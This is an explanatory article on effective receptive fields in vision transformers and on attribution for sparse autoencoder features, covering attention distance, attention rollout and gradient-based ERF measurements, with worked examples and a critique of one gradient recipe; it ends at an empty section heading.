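# Effective receptive fields and attribution for vision transformer tokens and sparse features

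## Tokens, sparse features and receptive fields

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch, and repeatedly mixes the tokens. At the input, a token depends only on the pixels of its own patch, but a few layers later it may depend on pixels anywhere in the image. The effective receptive field (ERF) of a token is the part of the image that measurably influences it, together with the strength of each influence.

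The idea of an effective receptive field comes from research on convolutional networks, older vision models that slide small filters over an image. It matters for vision transformers partly because researchers now try to label what single components respond to, usually by looking at the patches where a component is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) warn in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that this can mislead, because an active patch may merely accompany the image content that activated the component. Checking a label therefore requires tracing a token's content back to the image.

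### How a vision transformer works

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. A colour image 224 pixels on each side is divided into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so it holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, the patch embedding, to produce the patch's first token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, a token also has 768 entries, so this step need not lose any detail.

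The network then adds a second learned vector to each token, the position embedding, which is different for each grid position. Without it, the later layers would treat the image as an unordered bag of patches. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed it, accuracy on an ImageNet test with five labelled examples per class fell from about 64% to 61%. The network also puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197. The class token belongs to no patch, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image from which a classifier predicts the label.

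ViT-Base passes the tokens through 12 layers, each with two steps. The first is self-attention. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, each by a learned matrix. To update token i, it compares the query of i with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the value vectors. Each layer of ViT-Base runs 12 of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel with d = 64 and combines their outputs. The second step is a small two-layer network (an MLP) that processes each token separately, so only attention moves information from one patch to another.

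Neither step replaces the token. Each computes an update from a rescaled copy of the tokens and adds it to what was there before:

z′ = z + Attention(LayerNorm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LayerNorm(z′))

These additions are the residual connections. Because of them, a token at the end of ViT-Base is the sum of its patch embedding, its position embedding and 24 updates, and the content of its own patch has a direct route through the entire network. The running sum is often called the residual stream.

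Current models keep this basic architecture. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists the changes in two widely used models. DINOv2 adds a scaling step that stabilises training, and DINOv3 uses rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys. DINOv3 also has register tokens, which are extra tokens that, like the class token, don't correspond to any patch. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) follows the common practice of discarding the class and register tokens and keeping only the grid of patch tokens.

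### Sparse features

The 768 entries of a token are hard to interpret individually. Han and colleagues note that single units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things. A concept may also correspond to a direction in the 768-dimensional space that doesn't line up with any single entry. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the patch tokens of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP (which was trained on images paired with text).

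An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. With x for the token, W and D for learned matrices and b and c for learned offsets, the version that Stevens and colleagues use is

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The vector f holds one activation for each sparse feature and is much longer than x, with 24,576 entries in the SAEs studied. Each row of W detects one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes most activations to zero.

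In a toy example with two-dimensional tokens and three features, let the rows of W and the columns of D both be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let c be zero and every entry of b be −0.5. For the token x = (3, 0.4), the scores before ReLU are 2.5, −0.1 and −2.62, so f = (2.5, 0, 0) and only the first feature is active. The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.41. For the token (0.2, 2), the scores are −0.3, 1.5 and −2.22, so only the second feature is active. Computing one feature's activation for all 196 patch tokens of an image and colouring the grid by these values gives that feature's activation map. The tokens where the activation is above zero are the feature's firing tokens.

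Many SAEs enforce sparsity with a Top-K rule instead of a penalty, keeping only the k largest scores for each token. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) presents both versions. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trains Top-K SAEs on a frozen vision model and also fixes every decoder column at length one, so that an activation of 2.5 stands for the same distance along any feature's direction. The choice between Top-K and a penalty matters little for receptive fields, because in both cases a feature's activation at a token is a single number, and one can ask which pixels it depends on.

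### What a gradient measures

The most common tool for answering that question is the gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes when one pixel changes by a very small amount and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all pixels at once by working backwards from the output through the layers.

A gradient measures only the local effect of changing an input. In the toy SAE, the first feature's activation at the token (3, 0.4) has gradient 1 with respect to the token's first entry. At the token (0.2, 2), the same gradient is zero because the score is below the threshold. Raising the first entry there by 0.1 changes nothing, but raising it by 0.5 switches the feature on. A gradient also doesn't measure how much an input contributed to the output's current value. If y = 3a + b, with a = 0 and b = 5, the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, although all of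 y's value comes from b.

### Two incompatible statements about one token

The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the set of all input pixels that could influence it, given the network's connections. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) works out the simple arithmetic for convolutional networks in full. If every layer moves its filter one pixel at a time, a layer with a filter k pixels wide widens the field by k − 1, and the total width is one plus the sum of these increments. Layers that move their filters further multiply the increment of every later layer. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has a theoretical field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

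The literature contains two answers for the size of a vision transformer token's receptive field. Lee, Lee and Song (2021), in *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets*, write that the receptive fields of tokens are "determined by tokenization". They reason that patch embedding is equivalent to a convolution with a 16-pixel filter and a 16-pixel stride, and that later layers cannot adjust the receptive field because they do not change the number of tokens. This gives a receptive field of 16 pixels, about 30 times smaller than ResNet-50's. Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun (2021), in *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction*, say that the transformer has a "global receptive field at every stage after the initial embedding", because every token can attend to every other.

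Under the definition above, Ranftl and colleagues are right. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so one attention layer connects each token with all 196 patches. The figure of 16 pixels is correct for the patch embedding, where tokens enter the first layer, and Lee and colleagues use it to argue for a better embedding, but it does not describe tokens deeper in the network. Keeping one token per patch fixes the number of tokens but does not determine where their content comes from.

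Patch size and the theoretical receptive field don't show how much each patch matters to a token. One attention head could give a token's own value a weight of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 196 tokens, about 0.0005 each. Another could give all 197 tokens the same weight, about 0.005. In both cases the patch size is 16 pixels and the theoretical field is the whole image, but the first head's output comes almost entirely from the token's own patch, while the second's is an average over the whole image.

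The confusion persists in *Back to the Feature* (2026), which says that the patch structure "naturally limits the effective receptive field of individual tokens". The effective field depends on what the attention layers learned to do, so the patch structure cannot establish such a limit, though the claim may turn out to be roughly true of some models at some depths.

### The effective receptive field in convolutional networks

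Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the measure that most later work takes over. Let y be the output unit at the centre of some layer and x(i, j) the input pixel at position (i, j). They measure the impact of the pixel by the partial derivative

∂y / ∂x(i, j)

and define the ERF as the region of pixels whose impact is not negligible. To compute it they place a gradient of 1 on the central unit and 0 on all other units of that layer, then backpropagate to the image. In most networks the derivative depends on the input as well as on the learned weights, so they mainly report averages over many inputs. *VisionHOPE* (2026) still uses this definition to compare vision networks.

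Their main theoretical result concerns the shape of the field. It begins with the simplest possible network: n convolutional layers in a row, one channel each, filters k pixels wide moving one pixel at a time, every weight equal to one and no nonlinearity. Going backwards through a layer spreads each gradient value over k neighbouring pixels. A square filter of ones splits into a horizontal and a vertical part, so one dimension is enough to follow the argument. With k = 2, a single 1 at the output becomes

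1 1

then

1 2 1

then

1 3 3 1

and so on. These are the binomial coefficients, and each counts the paths that lead from a given pixel to the output unit. A pixel at the edge of the field has one path, while pixels near the middle have many. With k = 3 the rows run 1 1 1, then 1 2 3 2 1, then 1 3 6 7 6 3 1. Mathematicians know these as extended binomial coefficients, and they too approach the bell shape of a Gaussian as the rows get longer.

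The width follows from a comparison with a random walk. Divide the weights in a row by their sum, and they become the probabilities of where a walker stands after n independent steps. With k = 3 each step is −1, 0 or +1 with equal chance and has a variance of 2/3. Variances of independent steps add up, so after n steps the standard deviation is √(2n/3). For filters of any width, Luo and colleagues obtain

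σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

The effective field therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth. For 3-by-3 filters:

| Layers | Theoretical width (pixels) | Standard deviation (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 161 | 7.3 |

In the 20-layer case, about 95% of the weight along a line falls within two standard deviations of the centre, or about 15 of the 41 pixels. Of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) paths along that line, roughly 380 million start at the central pixel and exactly one starts at each end pixel, although the end pixels are still part of the theoretical field.

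Luo and colleagues show that when the weights are random with zero mean, rather than all equal to one, the average gradient is zero everywhere and its variance has the same Gaussian shape. For ReLU layers, they also assume that which units are switched on is independent of the weights and of the gradients arriving from above. The argument also requires the layers to share the same weights, or at least to have weights whose variances agree up to a constant factor. It gives only the overall shape, so single pixels can deviate. The predictions held up fairly well in simulations. The size of the effective receptive field grew as depth to the power 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5, and its share of the theoretical field fell as depth to the power −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5.

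Those measurements needed a cut-off because a Gaussian never reaches zero. Luo and colleagues counted every pixel whose gradient was above 4.55% of the value at the centre. For an ideal Gaussian, that puts the boundary about two and a half standard deviations from the centre, or 9 pixels in the 20-layer case. A higher cut-off would give a smaller field for the same network, so widths from different papers are only comparable when the cut-offs match.

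They also looked at two trained networks. One was a residual network that labelled every pixel of street scenes in the CamVid dataset. It had 16 residual blocks and four steps that halve the resolution, which gave it a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. Training widened its effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150, which still covered only around 7% of the theoretical field's area. The other network had a theoretical field of 74 pixels and classified the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. Its effective field also grew during training but still did not fill the image. Two networks are a small sample, but their wiring stayed fixed during training, so the growth came from changes in the weights.

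### Why attention breaks the argument

The Gaussian shape depends on each layer moving information only a short distance. A 3-by-3 convolution moves it by at most one pixel in any direction, so a distant pixel can reach the output only through the few paths whose many steps all point the same way. With full attention, every patch is one step from every token at each layer, so as many paths lead to a token from the far corner of the image as from an adjacent patch. The number of paths therefore gives no reason to expect a peak in the middle.

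Residual connections favour a token's own patch, but how much depends on the size of the attention updates. In a deliberately crude model, each of 12 layers keeps a token as it is and adds some multiple of the plain average of all 197 tokens, with everything else in the network ignored. If the multiple is 1, a token's own starting vector ends up with 0.53% of the total weight and every other starting vector with 0.51%. If the multiple is 0.1, the shares are 32% and 0.35%. With the same wiring, then, a token can be a near-perfect average of the image or depend heavily on its own patch. Neither pattern is Gaussian. Real vision transformers also seem to depart from the convolutional shape. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly Gaussian ERFs in residual networks and a different shape in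 vision transformers.

Attention weights are a further difficulty because they depend on the image. The network computes them from each image's queries and keys, whereas a convolutional filter is the same for every image and at every position. A token may therefore draw on one distant region in one photograph and a different region in the next. Changing a patch alters both the value vector it passes on and the weights with which tokens attend to it and to everything else. A gradient includes both effects, but a picture of the attention weights shows neither the values nor how the weights would shift. ReLU also makes a convolutional network's gradients depend on the image, but it only opens or closes short paths that already exist and cannot create a long one.

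So the definition by partial derivatives still applies to vision transformers, but the prediction about shape does not. The field has to be measured, and an average over thousands of images may not resemble the field for any one of them. For this reason, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, use the instance-specific ERF (iERF), a map for one image that scores each pixel or patch by its contribution to one chosen value inside the network. The scores can come from gradients or from other attribution methods. For a sparse feature, the chosen value is the feature's activation at a token where it fires, and the map covers all 196 patches, including those where the feature is inactive.

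## Comparing vision transformers with convolutional networks: gradients and attention distance

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) was the first prominent comparison of receptive fields in the two kinds of network. It covers four vision transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14) and two ResNets, one with 50 layers and a wider one with 152. B, L and H stand for Base, Large and Huge, and the number is the patch width in pixels. Most of the experiments use models trained on JFT-300M, an in-house Google dataset of about 300 million images.

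### Gradient maps

The measure is a variant of Luo and colleagues' partial derivative. At each layer, Raghu and colleagues computed the gradient of the activations at the centre of the feature map with respect to the input pixels. In a transformer, the centre is the token in the middle of the patch grid. They then averaged the absolute value of the gradient over all channels and over 32 random images. Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling.

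In the lower layers, the transformers had larger effective fields than the ResNets. The ResNet fields grew gradually with depth, while the transformer fields became much more global about halfway through the network. Even in late layers, the transformer maps kept a strong peak at the token's own patch. These results are heat maps without measured widths, so they show the fields' shapes and which are larger, but not by what factor.

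The spread across layers seems to come from training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) applies a similar gradient measure to transformers trained on retinal waves, the patterns of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. Field size increased from layer to layer in the trained models but hardly at all in untrained ones. The untrained models' gradient maps looked alike at every layer, although every token has access to the whole image from the first attention layer.

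### The peak at the token's own patch

Residual connections are a likely cause of the peak, since they carry each token forward unchanged and add updates to it. Raghu and colleagues tested this in ViT-B/32 by computing the same gradients on each sublayer's output before the network adds it to the token. The outputs of the attention sublayers depended far less on the token's own patch, and in the later sublayers that patch no longer dominated. So the attention updates gather information from across the image, and the peak returns when the network adds them to a token that still holds its original content.

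The maps for the MLP sublayers, by contrast, looked much the same before and after the addition, which makes sense because an MLP reads a single token that already contains its own patch's content. The addition also made little difference in ResNet-50, except in three blocks where the field looked smaller when measured without the shortcut.

A second measurement is the ratio of the length of the vector on the skip connection to the length of the update added to it. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, this ratio was much higher than in a ResNet throughout the network. Patch tokens received relatively large updates in the first half of the network and small ones in the second, while the class token showed the reverse. This is consistent with the gradient maps, where the patch tokens' receptive fields have spread by about the middle of the network. The later updates are too small to replace what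 the tokens already contain.

Raghu and colleagues also trained transformers with the skip connections missing from one block. The representations before and after that block no longer resembled each other, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle. This shows that skip connections preserve content in general, but they didn't measure receptive fields in these models, so we don't know whether the peak disappears without skip connections.

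Residual connections alone don't guarantee that a token's representation stays localised to its patch. Using a statistic that compares representations across many images, Raghu and colleagues found that final-layer tokens away from the image edge were most similar to the input patch at their own position. They then trained a transformer with the same residual connections to classify from the average of all its patch tokens instead of from a class token, and its final tokens were much less localised. This is probably because averaging gives every patch token a direct role in classification, so training favours tokens that carry image-wide information.

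### Mean attention distance

Gradients describe the combined effect of all layers up to a given point. To describe a single attention head, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the mean attention distance along with the original vision transformer. For the query token i it is

Dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · dist(i, j)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j and dist(i, j) is the distance between their patches in the image. Averaging over queries and images gives one number per head. A head in which every token attends only to itself has a distance of zero.

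A head that spread its weight evenly over a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches would have a mean attention distance of about 116 pixels, roughly half the image width. The mean would be about 86 pixels for a query in the middle of the image and about 160 for one in a corner. A long distance may therefore mean only that a head averages the whole image, rather than picking out particular distant content.

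Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance on 128 images and found that some heads in the lowest layers attended to much of the image while others attended only at or near the query. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images for the two lowest and two highest layers of their large models. They also found a mixture of local and global heads in the lowest layers and only global heads in the highest.

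Local and global heads also compute different things. Raghu and colleagues compared the output of groups of first-block heads, ranging from the most local to the most global, with the lower layers of a ResNet. The similarity fell steadily as the group's mean attention distance rose.

The lowest layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 developed local attention when trained with the larger dataset, but not when trained on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images). ViT-B/32 developed it in both cases. Raghu and colleagues connect this to accuracy, because the two large models are much less accurate without the larger dataset, while they report that ViT-B/32 performs similarly either way.

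The connection between local heads and good performance is rather weak, and three models in two training conditions can't establish that it is causal. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' results, pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L/16 from 76.5% to 87.1%. But it also raised the accuracy of the smaller ViT-B/32 from 73.4% to 80.7%, even though that model had local heads in both cases.

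### Why attention weights are not a receptive field

Dosovitskiy and colleagues call attention distance "analogous to receptive field size in CNNs" (convolutional networks). The analogy works best in the first layer, where the token at position j contains only patch j. A few layers later, that token holds content from many patches, so a head that attends only to adjacent tokens can still bring in information from the far side of the image.

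*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) demonstrates this in video transformers. The experiment ranked all heads by mean spatial attention distance, kept either the shorter-range or the longer-range half, and measured how strongly distant tokens responded to a perturbation at one position. The response was stronger with the long-range heads in early layers, but the short-range heads gradually overtook them in deeper layers because their short steps added up across layers.

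Attention weights also don't account for the value vectors they multiply. A token with weight 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, which is four times as long.

Attention distance describes the update a layer adds to the residual stream, not the resulting token. In the upper layers, every head attends widely, but the updates to patch tokens are small compared with the tokens themselves, so attention distance can be long while a token still mostly represents its own patch. Later layers may also amplify or cancel an update, and the weights of one layer are not enough to determine which.

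Taking a mean loses further information. A head that gives half its weight to the query's own patch and half to a patch 200 pixels away has a mean distance of 100 pixels, and so does a head that attends only to patches 100 pixels away. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a head in SigLIP, an image encoder trained on images paired with text, in which every patch sends about a third of its attention to the same patch. Much of that head's mean distance would then reflect how far each query is from that patch.

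### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed a partial repair in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Their method, attention rollout, follows the weights back through all layers and includes the residual connections. It averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer into one matrix W, then mixes W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token's copy of itself:

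A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices over the layers gives the rollout:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Each row of R sums to one and gives each input token's share in one output token. The matrix multiplication adds up all paths from the input token to the output token, weighting each path by the product of the weights along it.

Take three tokens and uniform attention, so that every entry of W is 1/3. After one layer, a token's share in itself is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and each of the other two has a share of 1/6. After a second identical layer the token's own share is

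2/3 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1/6 + 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/2

and the share of each other token is

2/3 × 1/6 + 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/4

The raw attention weights in the second layer are 1/3 for all three tokens and give no sign of this difference.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage almost vanished on DistilBERT, a larger pre-trained model they tested on sentiment, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that these tests used no benchmark independent of the network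 and compared rollout only with raw attention. It proposes a method that adds gradients and a relevance score for each head.

The equal split between attention and residual is an assumption that greatly affects the result in a deep network. If attention is uniform, 12 layers with an equal split turn each of the 197 tokens into a near-perfect average of them all, so the central peak disappears. If the residual connection had a weight of 0.8 instead, a token's own patch would keep 7.3% of the total, against 0.47% for each other token. Raghu and colleagues found that most information in a vision transformer passes through the skip connections, which suggests that a residual weight of one half is too low, at least for patch tokens in the upper layers.

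Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and the differences between heads. Its entries are never negative, so it can't represent a patch that lowers an activation. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a patch would change them. A more basic problem for work on sparse features is that rollout produces one map per token, so two features that fire at the same token for different reasons would get the same map.

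Researchers still use rollout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it to show which image regions the class token of ViT-L/16 draws on. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a version to the SigLIP encoder inside Google's Gemma 3, using only the last several layers and the most focused heads. Because this version covers only the last several layers, it traces attention back to tokens that earlier layers have already mixed, not to the image itself. Selecting the most focused heads also makes the maps look more focused than the encoder's attention is overall.

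### Newer encoders

The original pattern reappears in SigLIP, where mean attention distances vary widely between heads in the lower half of the encoder and most heads in the upper half attend across the image. *Manager* (2025) plots these distances for SigLIP inside LLaVA-OV, a model that answers questions about images. There is less evidence for SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2. *CoME-VL* (2026) shows what it calls rollout maps for individual layers of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, but it does not multiply attention across layers, as rollout does, and it reports no distances.

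Heads in the second half of DINOv3 Base seem to attend over fairly similar distances. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compares two small groups of these heads on 64 images and reports that their mean attention distances differ by 0.87 patches. That is 41% of the largest difference between any two heads, which is therefore only about 2.1 patches.

Attention distance does not always rise steadily with depth. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer ViT-L/16 with the DINOv3 recipe, but only on ImageNet and without register tokens, so their model differs from the released DINOv3. They measured attention distance between patches on 12,419 images. The average distance was shortest around layer 11 and increased over much of the remaining network. They also trained a model that started with four layers and gained more during training,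 and its short-range attention occurred around layers 3 to 6. Both models had the same final architecture and training images, so the way attention distance changes with depth depends on how training proceeds.

This result also qualifies the earlier finding by Raghu and colleagues that large transformers trained on ImageNet alone lacked local attention in their lowest layers. The model of Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues had the same size and patch width and was also trained only on ImageNet, yet it developed a localised phase in the middle of the network. The models' different training objectives may explain the difference.

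For the released DINOv3, the most detailed numbers come from Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026), who developed a faster approximation of attention in *MEROS*. They ran the Base model on five photographs at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, which gives 16,384 patches. For each query they separated a local tile of 16 by 16 patches from the rest of the image and recorded how much attention each part received. The ranges below are medians for the five photographs, in a middle layer and in the last one:

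| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the local tile | 10–16% | 6–11% |
| Attention to distant patches | 72–80% | 84–90% |

A patch inside the tile receives between 4.3 and 13.5 times as much attention as a patch outside it. But the tile contains only 1.6% of the patches, and the patches outside it, which are 63 times as numerous, together receive most of the attention. The same head can therefore fairly be called local or global, depending on whether one counts attention per patch or in total. These measurements cover only five photographs, and their resolution is much higher than in the older measurements, which increases the share of attention that goes to distant patches.

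Yu and colleagues also changed the attention, which gives better evidence of influence than the attention weights do. In one version, each query could attend only to the roughly 2,300 tokens nearest to its tile, plus the class and register tokens. The final patch tokens then had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original ones, and accuracy on segmentation (labelling every pixel) fell by up to 14.7 points. In another version, each query attended to the same number of tokens, but most were sampled at random from the whole image, and each sampled token was counted eight times to make up for the missing ones. The similarity was then 0.99, and accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points.

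Distant patches therefore affect the content of DINOv3's tokens, but for most of that content it hardly matters which distant patches a token attends to. An average similarity of 0.99 still allows for exceptions, such as a sparse feature that depends on one small object on the far side of the image.

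## Two recipes for measuring a token's receptive field

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not how strongly a pixel influences the resulting token. Two papers from 2023 try to measure that influence directly, for a model in general rather than for one image. The first uses gradients to produce a heat map, and the second adds noise to tokens to produce a radius in pixels.

### The averaged gradient

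The gradient recipe comes from Kim and colleagues, in their study of Gaussian attention bias. It adapts a procedure that the same group, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, had used on convolutional networks. Let x be the image and y the tokens after the last layer and a final LayerNorm, with D entries (channels) per token. The recipe takes the token n in the middle of the grid and averages its channels:

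Y = (1/D) Σ_d y(n, d)

The token is now a single number, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. Treating the channels separately would take 768 passes in ViT-Base. But opposite effects cancel, so a pixel that raises one channel and lowers another by the same amount counts as having no influence, even though it changes the token.

Each pixel has three colour values, so the next step averages the gradient over them:

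G(i, j) = (1/3) Σ_c ∂Y/∂x(i, j, c)

G measures the token's response to making a pixel slightly brighter in all three colours at once. If a token reacts to the contrast between red and green, its gradient might be +1 for red and −1 for green, and G would be zero.

The last step sets negative values to zero and averages over a set S of images:

R(i, j) = (1/|S|) Σ ReLU(G(i, j))

Without the ReLU, a pixel that raises Y in one image and lowers it in another would seem irrelevant. The 2021 paper advises processing one image at a time so that nothing cancels before the ReLU. A pixel that lowers Y in every image still disappears from the map. This omission is harmless where positive and negative gradients are equally common and equally large, because R is then half the average absolute gradient.

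Averaging also hides influences whose location varies between images. If a token always draws on the nearest face, the averaged map shows only weak, diffuse influence. The recipe also covers only one position in one layer. A 14 by 14 grid has no exact middle, so the "central" patch is half a patch off-centre.

Kim and colleagues applied the recipe to ViT-Base with patches 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide and to several other models. The maps peak strongly on the token's own patch, in line with the earlier heat maps of Raghu and colleagues. Other patches contribute only slightly, with nearby patches contributing more than distant ones. ViT-L/16 had a wider field than smaller models. DeiT and BEiT, which have nearly the same architecture but different training, gave similar maps. XCiT and Swin, which both contain extra modules through which neighbouring patches exchange information, gave wider ones.

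### Where the distance effect comes from

Without position embeddings, self-attention has no information about where a patch is. Distance could then affect attention only indirectly, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike and a head may attend to similar content.

Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the position embeddings of trained models with random values and measuring the field again. Adjacent patches then contributed only about as much as distant ones, so similarity of content was evidently not enough to preserve the distance effect. The intervention is crude, though, because it gave the rest of the network inputs unlike any it had seen in training.

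Some of their models use a relative position bias, a learned number B for each pair of patches that enters the attention weights directly:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ)

Randomising B is a somewhat cleaner test because it leaves the tokens entering the first layer unchanged. The bias becomes related to distance through training, since in an untrained model the two are unrelated. In a trained ViT-B/16, a two-dimensional Gaussian centred near the query patch, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 patches, fits the first layer's bias with an R² of 0.914 (1 would be a perfect fit). R² is 0.573 in the second layer and between 0.81 and 0.90 in layers 3 to 10. In the last two layers it is 0.012 and 0.004, so the bias there is not Gaussian.

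These fits describe the bias, not the effective receptive field. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so raising the bias by 1 multiplies a patch's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, and a Gaussian bias doesn't produce Gaussian attention. Attention also depends on the queries and keys. Kim and colleagues averaged the bias over heads before plotting it, and heads that favour opposite sides of the query could average to a symmetric hill even if no single head has one.

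They then built the pattern in from the start of training by adding a Gaussian to the bias, with its height and width learned in each layer. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 0.102 percentage points, or about 51 of the 50,000 validation images, and that of ViT-M/16 by 0.025 points. Gains were larger on some smaller datasets, including 2.5 to 3.2 points on Stanford Cars. The ImageNet result suggests that a model with enough data learns most of what it needs from position without the added Gaussian. Accuracy gains are also weak support for the measurement, since a useful bias could improve accuracy even if the ERF maps were wrong.

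### The final LayerNorm cancels the channel average

There is a problem in the first step of the gradient recipe. LayerNorm takes a token z with mean m and standard deviation s over its channels and computes

y(d) = g(d) · (z(d) − m) / s + b(d)

where g and b are learned gains and offsets. By the definition of a mean, the differences z(d) − m sum to zero. If every gain has the same value g, the channel average is therefore

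Y = (g / sD) · Σ_d (z(d) − m) + mean(b) = mean(b)

This is a constant. It doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient is zero at every pixel.

For example, LayerNorm without gains or offsets turns the three-channel token (3, 1, 2) into (1.22, −1.22, 0) and (7, 1, 1) into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), and both average to zero. With gains of 1.2, 0.8 and 1, the averages become 0.163 and 0.141. The tokens then differ in Y only because the gains are unequal.

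In a trained model, the recipe thus measures

Y = mean(b) + (1/D) Σ_d (g(d) − mean(g)) · (z(d) − m) / s

Each channel is weighted in proportion to how far its gain is from the average gain, so a channel with near-average gain hardly affects the map, however much information about the image it carries. The map is a receptive field, but only for one direction in the token's space, and there is no obvious reason to care about that direction.

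The problem is worse for untrained models. LayerNorm normally starts with every gain at one and every offset at zero, which makes Y zero for all images, so the map should be blank apart from rounding error. Kim and colleagues compared untrained models of different sizes, found no difference between their fields, and concluded that the wider field of the trained ViT-L/16 was due partly to its learned weights. But under the formula as written, untrained models could not have differed, whatever their attention layers did. The published maps may come from a slightly different calculation, such as one that stops before the final LayerNorm, so this doesn't show an error in the experiment, but the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

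The same averaging was harmless in the 2021 work on ResNets. A ResNet's last feature map comes out of a ReLU rather than a LayerNorm, so its channels don't have to add up to a fixed value.

Simply moving the measurement to before the final LayerNorm wouldn't be a good fix. Y would then be m, the mean of the unnormalised token, which LayerNorm subtracts. In the standard design, every attention and MLP step receives the tokens through a LayerNorm, so m affects no later step. The map would have a non-zero gradient, but it would describe a part of the token that the network doesn't use.

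Raghu and colleagues avoided the problem by taking absolute gradients channel by channel. One can also use less computation by replacing the equal weights 1/D with random weights that have mean zero and variance one, and averaging the squared gradient over several draws. In expectation, this average equals the sum of the squared gradients of all the channels. For a sparse feature, the encoder already specifies which direction to differentiate, so averaging channels is unnecessary.

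There is independent evidence that training changes the field. *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, by Huang, Kotar and colleagues, compares trained and untrained vision transformers with convolutional networks. They summed the outputs in the central part of each layer and took the absolute gradient with respect to the pixels. This doesn't involve the final LayerNorm, so the gradient doesn't vanish. If the sum includes all channels, it is again proportional to m, but in an untrained network with random weights that direction should be about as representative as any other.

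In the untrained transformer, the attention output before the residual addition depended on the whole image almost uniformly, apart from the central patches. After training, it depended more on the surroundings of the centre, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues saw when they randomised the position embeddings. With the residual included, both trained and untrained tokens depended mainly on their own patch, and the trained models' fields grew with depth roughly as in a convolutional network. Training can therefore narrow the attention output's field while the token's field grows from layer to layer, so anyone claiming that training widens or narrows receptive fields needs to specify which field they mean.

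### Disturbing one token at a time

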